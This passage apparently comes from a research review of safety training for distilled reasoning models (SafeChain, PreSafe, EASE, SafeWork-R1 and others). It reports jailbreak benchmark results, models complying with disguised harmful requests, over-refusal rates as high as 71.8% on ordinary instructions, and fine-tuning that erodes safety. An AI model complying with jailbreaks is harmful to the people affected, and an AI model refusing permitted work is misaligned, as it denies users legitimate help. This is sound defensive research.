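Ordinary safety data contain no reasoning, unlike most of the data that trained the R1 students. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a safety dataset that includes reasoning. The researchers took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless, and had R1-Distill-Llama-70B answer each one five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard rated all five answers safe, then chose one of the five at random. The resulting dataset, SafeChain, has 40,000 examples, 17,888 of them with harmful prompts.

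Researchers trained the 7B and 8B R1 students on SafeChain with supervised fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained both students on the same prompts with safe answers from GPT-3.5, which contain no reasoning.

| | 7B, before | 7B, GPT-3.5 answers | 7B, SafeChain | 8B, before | 8B, GPT-3.5 answers | 8B, SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, StrongREJECT | 63.6% | 4.8% | 46.6% | 53.4% | 1.9% | 37.7% |
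| Unsafe responses, WildJailbreak | 50.4% | 3.2% | 38.8% | 51.2% | 2.8% | 37.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.0% | 75.7% | 79.5% | 74.1% | 69.7% | 74.1% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 79.4% | 83.6% | 86.6% | 70.0% | 83.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (hard coding problems) | 39.3% | 14.5% | 39.6% | 40.4% | 17.4% | 40.5% |

Training on SafeChain reduced the students' skill only slightly, but both still responded unsafely to more than a third of harmful requests. Training on GPT-3.5's answers almost eliminated unsafe responses but cut the LiveCodeBench scores by more than half. The scores probably fell because the students learned to skip their reasoning, not because they lost the ability to program. The same training raised the 7B student's score on HumanEval, a set of easier coding problems, from 39.0% to 62.2%.

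SafeChain's modest effect on safety may come from its teacher, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which responded unsafely to 44.7% of StrongREJECT requests. Filtering removed the teacher's unsafe answers, but it also removed every prompt on which the teacher had failed even once, and those may be the most useful prompts for training a student model.

When Jiang and colleagues forced the reasoning section to be empty, both students became much safer without further training, and unsafe responses on StrongREJECT fell to 0.3% for each. This fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the opening of the reasoning often decides whether an R1 student complies. Part of the drop may come from the measurement, since the judge rated the reasoning and answer together and an empty reasoning section left less text to mark as unsafe. All the prompts were harmful, so it is unclear whether the students would also have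 refused harmless ones. Without reasoning, the students also lose the main skill they gained from distillation.

### SafeChain on other models

In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested SafeChain on a wider range of models. They compared it with R2D, which trains models to consider safety as they reason, and with their own method, PreSafe. Each cell below gives the share of StrongREJECT requests that the model failed to refuse, then the share of 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions that it refused.

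| Model | Before | SafeChain | R2D | PreSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.0% / 4.0% | 45.2% / 9.6% | 16.3% / 38.2% | 5.4% / 11.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.9% / 4.4% | 38.8% / 7.8% | 8.1% / 44.8% | 7.1% / 7.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.6% / 7.8% | 47.1% / 1.0% | 5.8% / 37.2% | 4.8% / 8.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.0% / 16.8% | 51.6% / 8.6% | 9.4% / 50.0% | 2.9% / 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.4% / 11.8% | 40.7% / 11.0% | 1.5% / 71.8% | 4.5% / 10.8% |

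SafeChain helped the 7B and 8B students about as much as in the original study, but it made both Qwen3 models less safe on these plain requests. The Qwen3 models began safer than the DeepSeek students, and perhaps safer than SafeChain's teacher, so imitating that teacher may have reduced their safety to its level. Both Qwen3 models improved by 8 to 9 points on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, the source of SafeChain's prompts.

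PreSafe builds on the observation that these models refuse far more reliably with their reasoning switched off. Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether a safe model, such as the student without its reasoning, would refuse a prompt. They then fine-tuned the student on about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless prompts, so that it would refuse the harmful ones before reasoning and reason as usual about the rest. The loss has an extra term:

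$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda\,\big[\,q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\big].$$

Here $q$ is the classifier's probability that a safe model would refuse. A temporary linear layer computes $p$, the student's estimate of the same probability, from its activations on the prompt. The extra term trains the student to encode the refusal decision in those activations before it starts reasoning, and the researchers discard the layer after training. On the 7B student, SFT alone lowered harmful compliance to 11.2% on StrongREJECT and 53.6% on WildJailbreak. Adding the extra term lowered these rates to 5.4% and 18.8%, so it helped more with the disguised requests in WildJailbreak.

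R2D reduced Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance to 1.5%, but the model then refused 71.8% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca. PreSafe did much better, although Alpaca's instructions seldom sound dangerous, so XSTest would be a harder test of over-refusal.

### Retraining the whole R1 series

Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom retrained all six R1 students and DeepSeek-R1 itself, using SFT to update all parameters. They built a dataset of about 50,000 examples, combining safety instructions on topics such as discrimination with reasoning examples meant to preserve the models' skills. They then repeated their Chinese safety tests. The results below are averages over the six students and the six Instruct models of the same sizes.

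| | Instruct models | Students before retraining | Students after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content identified | 76.2% | 74.0% | 83.1% |
| Refused | 60.7% | 59.4% | 66.9% |
| Responsible response | 55.6% | 50.7% | 65.9% |
| Harmful answer | 5.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

The retrained students did better than the Instruct models on every measure. Harmful answers fell by half, but they were already rare, so this prevented fewer than two harmful answers per hundred questions. For all seven models together, the paper's text gives the rise in refusals as 18.39 points, but its table shows 60.54% rising to 68.93%, or 8.39 points.

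The loss of reasoning ability was small. On MATH-500, the largest drop was 3.1 points, for the 8B student. LiveCodeBench scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points, while the 14B student gained 5.0 points on GPQA, a test of advanced science. The reasoning examples may explain the small losses, but the team reported no version trained without them. The safety data covered some of the same topics as the safety test, which may have inflated the safety gains. The team did not measure over-refusal.

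### Deliberative alignment

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe how developers adapt deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss-20b, to small models. They start with a written policy for each kind of harm. A reasoning model, the teacher, receives a prompt $x$ with the relevant policy $\pi$ and writes a chain of reasoning $c$ and an answer $r$. A judge model filters out unsafe answers. The student then trains on the rest without seeing the policy:

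$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_S(c, r \mid x), \qquad (c,r) \sim p_T(\cdot \mid x, \pi).$$

Because the policy is missing from the student's input, the student has to learn to reproduce the reasoning that follows from it. This removes the need to include a long policy in every prompt. Developers often add reinforcement learning afterwards, in which a judge model scores the answers.

### EASE and the cost of reasoning every time

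Reasoning about safety before every answer slows a model down, which matters on a phone. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) trained small models to do it only when a request looks like a disguised attack. These models were ordinary chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 that already refused most plain harmful requests. The experiment therefore tests whether the method strengthens existing safety training, not whether it can restore safety training to a model that capability distillation left without it.

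In the first stage, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote policy-based reasoning for 10,000 harmful prompts, and the students trained on the examples that passed a safety filter. In the second stage, the researchers sent 10,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak to the original student and selected 1,500 that it failed to refuse. They trained the student to reason about those requests, but to respond without reasoning first to 1,000 plain harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary tasks.

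| | Original | Refusal training | Deliberative alignment | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, WildJailbreak compliance | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, WildJailbreak compliance | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, WildJailbreak compliance | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K accuracy | 63.8% | 63.0% | 62.7% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K accuracy | 70.2% | 66.2% | 69.9% | 69.8% |
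| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tokens per answer to a common-sense question | 29 | 30 | 317 | 31 |

The refusal-training models learned from the same harmful prompts, so teaching models to reason seems to help against disguised requests. EASE also had almost no effect on accuracy or on the length of ordinary answers. Its advantage over deliberative alignment is less certain on prompts from outside WildJailbreak, which supplied both the training and test prompts. On DAN, a collection of real jailbreak prompts from the internet, the 1.5B model complied with 3.5% of prompts after EASE and 2.2% after deliberative alignment.

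The second stage mainly saved time. Without it, the 1.5B model complied with 6.5% of WildJailbreak requests, slightly fewer than with it, but used an average of 272 tokens to answer a common-sense question. Training on prompts that the student had failed on also helped, since compliance was 10.2% when the prompts were chosen at random. Shi and colleagues measured general ability with questions on knowledge, common sense and mathematics, which would be a weak test for over-refusal.

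### Teachers that do not pass on their safety

Shi and colleagues found that a 1.5B student learned safety reasoning better from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B than from the full DeepSeek-R1. They suggest that small students cannot follow the reasoning of a much stronger model. In a broader test, Pathmanathan and Huang paired seven teachers with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found no simple rule that small students learn worse from much stronger teachers.

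Larger teachers gave safer answers to the training prompts, but their students were not reliably safer. Pathmanathan and Huang call this an alignment gap between teacher and student, and it remained after reinforcement learning for safety. Smaller teachers also came with a loss of general ability. Qwen2.5 14B lost 48% to 57% of its general ability, as measured by GSM8K and MMLU, after learning from the 1.5B R1 student.

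The students' refusals were also inconsistent. For many requests that had drawn an unsafe answer, more than half of eight sampled answers were safe. The researchers trace the unsafe answers to the model from which each student started. (They call it the base model, but all six were chat models.) For an answer of $L$ tokens, they compared the trained student $S$ with its starting checkpoint $S_0$ at every position:

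$$\overline{D} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} \text{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}) \,\|\, p_{S_0}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big).$$

This average was lower for unsafe answers, meaning the student's probabilities on that text had moved less from the starting checkpoint's. The two models' activations at the last token were also more alike.

That is weaker evidence about the cause than it may seem. The students trained on safe reasoning, so their probabilities should have changed most on such text. Any unsafe answer would then look closer to the starting checkpoint, whether or not the unsafe behaviour came from that checkpoint.

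The similarity is still useful for choosing between answers. The researchers sampled eight answers and kept the one whose activations least resembled those of the starting checkpoint. On three benchmarks, this produced a relative reduction in harmful compliance of 28% to 35% after supervised fine-tuning and 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning. The method requires generating eight answers instead of one and keeping a copy of the starting checkpoint. It also lowered scores on GSM8K and MMLU by 5% to 11%.

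### A case in which safety data did harm

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three small chat models refuse harmful requests in many languages. They sent 28,190 prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and used LoRA to train the small models on its answers. They tested the small models on MultiJail, a different set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. On this test, o1-mini complied 3.1% of the time.

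| | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance before | 12.5% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Harmful compliance, all of o1-mini's answers | 13.9% | 21.6% | 8.3% |
| Harmful compliance, simple refusals only | 5.9% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| GSM8K before | 70.4% | 60.6% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K, all of o1-mini's answers | 62.6% | 53.0% | 87.5% |
| GSM8K, simple refusals only | 61.5% | 55.3% | 87.7% |

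Repeated training runs confirmed the rise for Gemma (19.7% on average) and Qwen (8.6%), but not for Llama. Llama's four runs averaged 12.4%, just below its original rate. (The paper reports this average as 12.73%, but the individual results average 12.37%.) Llama did give fewer safe answers on average, because more of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent.

Most of the increase in Qwen's harmfulness came from its answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The training data contained no Swahili or Javanese, yet Qwen's answers in those languages became more coherent as well as more harmful. Part of the increase may therefore reflect better language skills rather than weaker refusals.

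The training settings do not seem to be the cause. Gemma's harmful compliance rate still reached 19.8% when the researchers updated all of its parameters, and no learning rate they tried made the students safer overall. The rate also rose in larger models, from 3.2% to 11.6% in Llama 2 13B and from 4.8% to 11.6% in Gemma 3 12B, though Qwen3-14B hardly changed.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues partly blame "boundary answers", which are safe but discuss a sensitive subject in detail. For example, when asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini discussed motorways and unemployment while condemning the regime. A judge model labelled 33.1% of o1-mini's answers as boundary answers, 57.2% as simple refusals and 9.7% as neither. When the researchers trained the students on the simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were originally, and Gemma's rise shrank from 16.6 points to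 7.0.

The rerun is good evidence that the content of the answers matters, but not that the boundary answers caused the damage. It also left out the 2,734 answers labelled as neither, which include any where o1-mini complied with a harmful request. Students could have learned to comply by copying those. The rerun also used 43% less data, and the researchers did not train any students on a random sample of the same size for comparison.

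They also suggest that distillation amplifies a teacher's occasional mistakes. Removing both kinds of answer at once makes it impossible to separate this effect from that of boundary answers. Training on everything except the answers labelled as neither would test this directly.

They consider catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier learning, the main cause, and cite the losses on GSM8K. But in their own rerun, Llama lost slightly more mathematics ability with simple refusals than with all the answers, yet its harmful compliance fell by more than half. If forgetting were the main cause, safety should not have recovered while the mathematics scores stayed low. Forgetting might still explain some of Gemma's remaining rise.

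They also argue that the students learned only the wording of o1-mini's refusals, not the reasoning behind them. But GPT-3.5's answers contained no reasoning either, and training on those answers made the R1 students in the SafeChain experiment far safer. A more likely problem is the choice of prompts, many of which invited a discussion rather than a refusal. Bianchi and colleagues had chosen prompts that their teacher would mostly refuse.

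### How much reasoning ability safety training costs

*Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a reasoning model to be safe restored its safety but reduced its reasoning ability, and named this cost the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it by comparing a model with its own starting checkpoint. If $J(\theta)$ is the model's reasoning score, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are its parameters before and after safety training, then

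$$\text{tax} = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big).$$

Safety training on GPT-3.5's answers lowered the 7B student's LiveCodeBench score by 24.8 points, while training on SafeChain did not lower it. The loss therefore depends heavily on the form of the safety data.

A model can also become much safer with almost no measured loss in performance. In *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained R1-Distill-Llama-70B with reinforcement learning, using other models to score the safety, values and knowledge in its answers. Harmful responses fell from 21.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench and from 62.0% to 0.2% on StrongREJECT. The model's score fell by 1.4 points on MATH-500 but rose by 8.6 on LiveCodeBench. Its score on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 96.8% to 98.0%, so it did not become safer by refusing all kinds of requests more often.

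The low over-refusal may come from the safety scorer, which the laboratory trained to recognise unnecessary refusals as well as unsafe answers. The reasoning scores are harder to interpret because the training rewarded general ability along with safety. A version trained only for ability might have gained more, and the tax, as defined, would not include that difference. The method is also expensive, and its software was designed for training on about a thousand GPUs. But it worked on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images and text. That model's scores improved on every safety test, and none of its general scores fell.

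*ThinkSafe* offers an approach that needs less computing, in which the student writes its own safety data. The researchers steer the student towards refusing, then train it on the reasoning it produces. On Qwen3-0.6B, this gave better safety than a common form of reinforcement learning, with similar reasoning ability and much less computing time. The result fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers disturbs its behaviour less than training it on someone else's. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other approaches, including freezing the parameters most important for reasoning and using shorter reasoning in the safety data.

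Small tests can hide or exaggerate a loss of reasoning ability after safety training. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that many of these studies use, has only 30 problems. After training on SafeChain, the number solved rose from 5 to 13 for the 8B student and fell from 12 to 10 for the 7B student.

### Tests after further fine-tuning

People who download a repaired model may fine-tune it again. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested this on a Llama 3.1 model that had received safety training with DPO. The model complied with none of the HEx-PHI requests at first, and with 66.96% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. Using 5,000 examples raised the rate only to 67.88%, so 100 were enough to cause nearly all of the damage.

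The studies of SafeChain, EASE and the other repairs report no such test.

| Safety training | Over-refusal | Further fine-tuning on harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | Tested later by Chen and colleagues, on ordinary instructions | Not tested |
| PreSafe | Tested on ordinary instructions | Not tested |
| China Unicom's retraining | Not tested | Not tested |
| EASE | Not tested | Not tested |
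| Pathmanathan and Huang's students | Not tested | Not tested; further safety training only |
| o1-mini's answers | Not tested | Not tested |
| SafeWork-R1 | Tested on XSTest | Not tested |

A student that refuses a disguised request only after reasoning about it could stop refusing if later training on everyday datasets such as Dolly, which contain no reasoning, teaches it to answer at once. However, Qi and colleagues made Llama 2 Chat's refusals last much better by training it to refuse partway through a harmful answer, and reasoning about safety might give similar protection. China Unicom has published its retrained models, so other researchers could check this by fine-tuning them on Dolly and repeating the safety tests.
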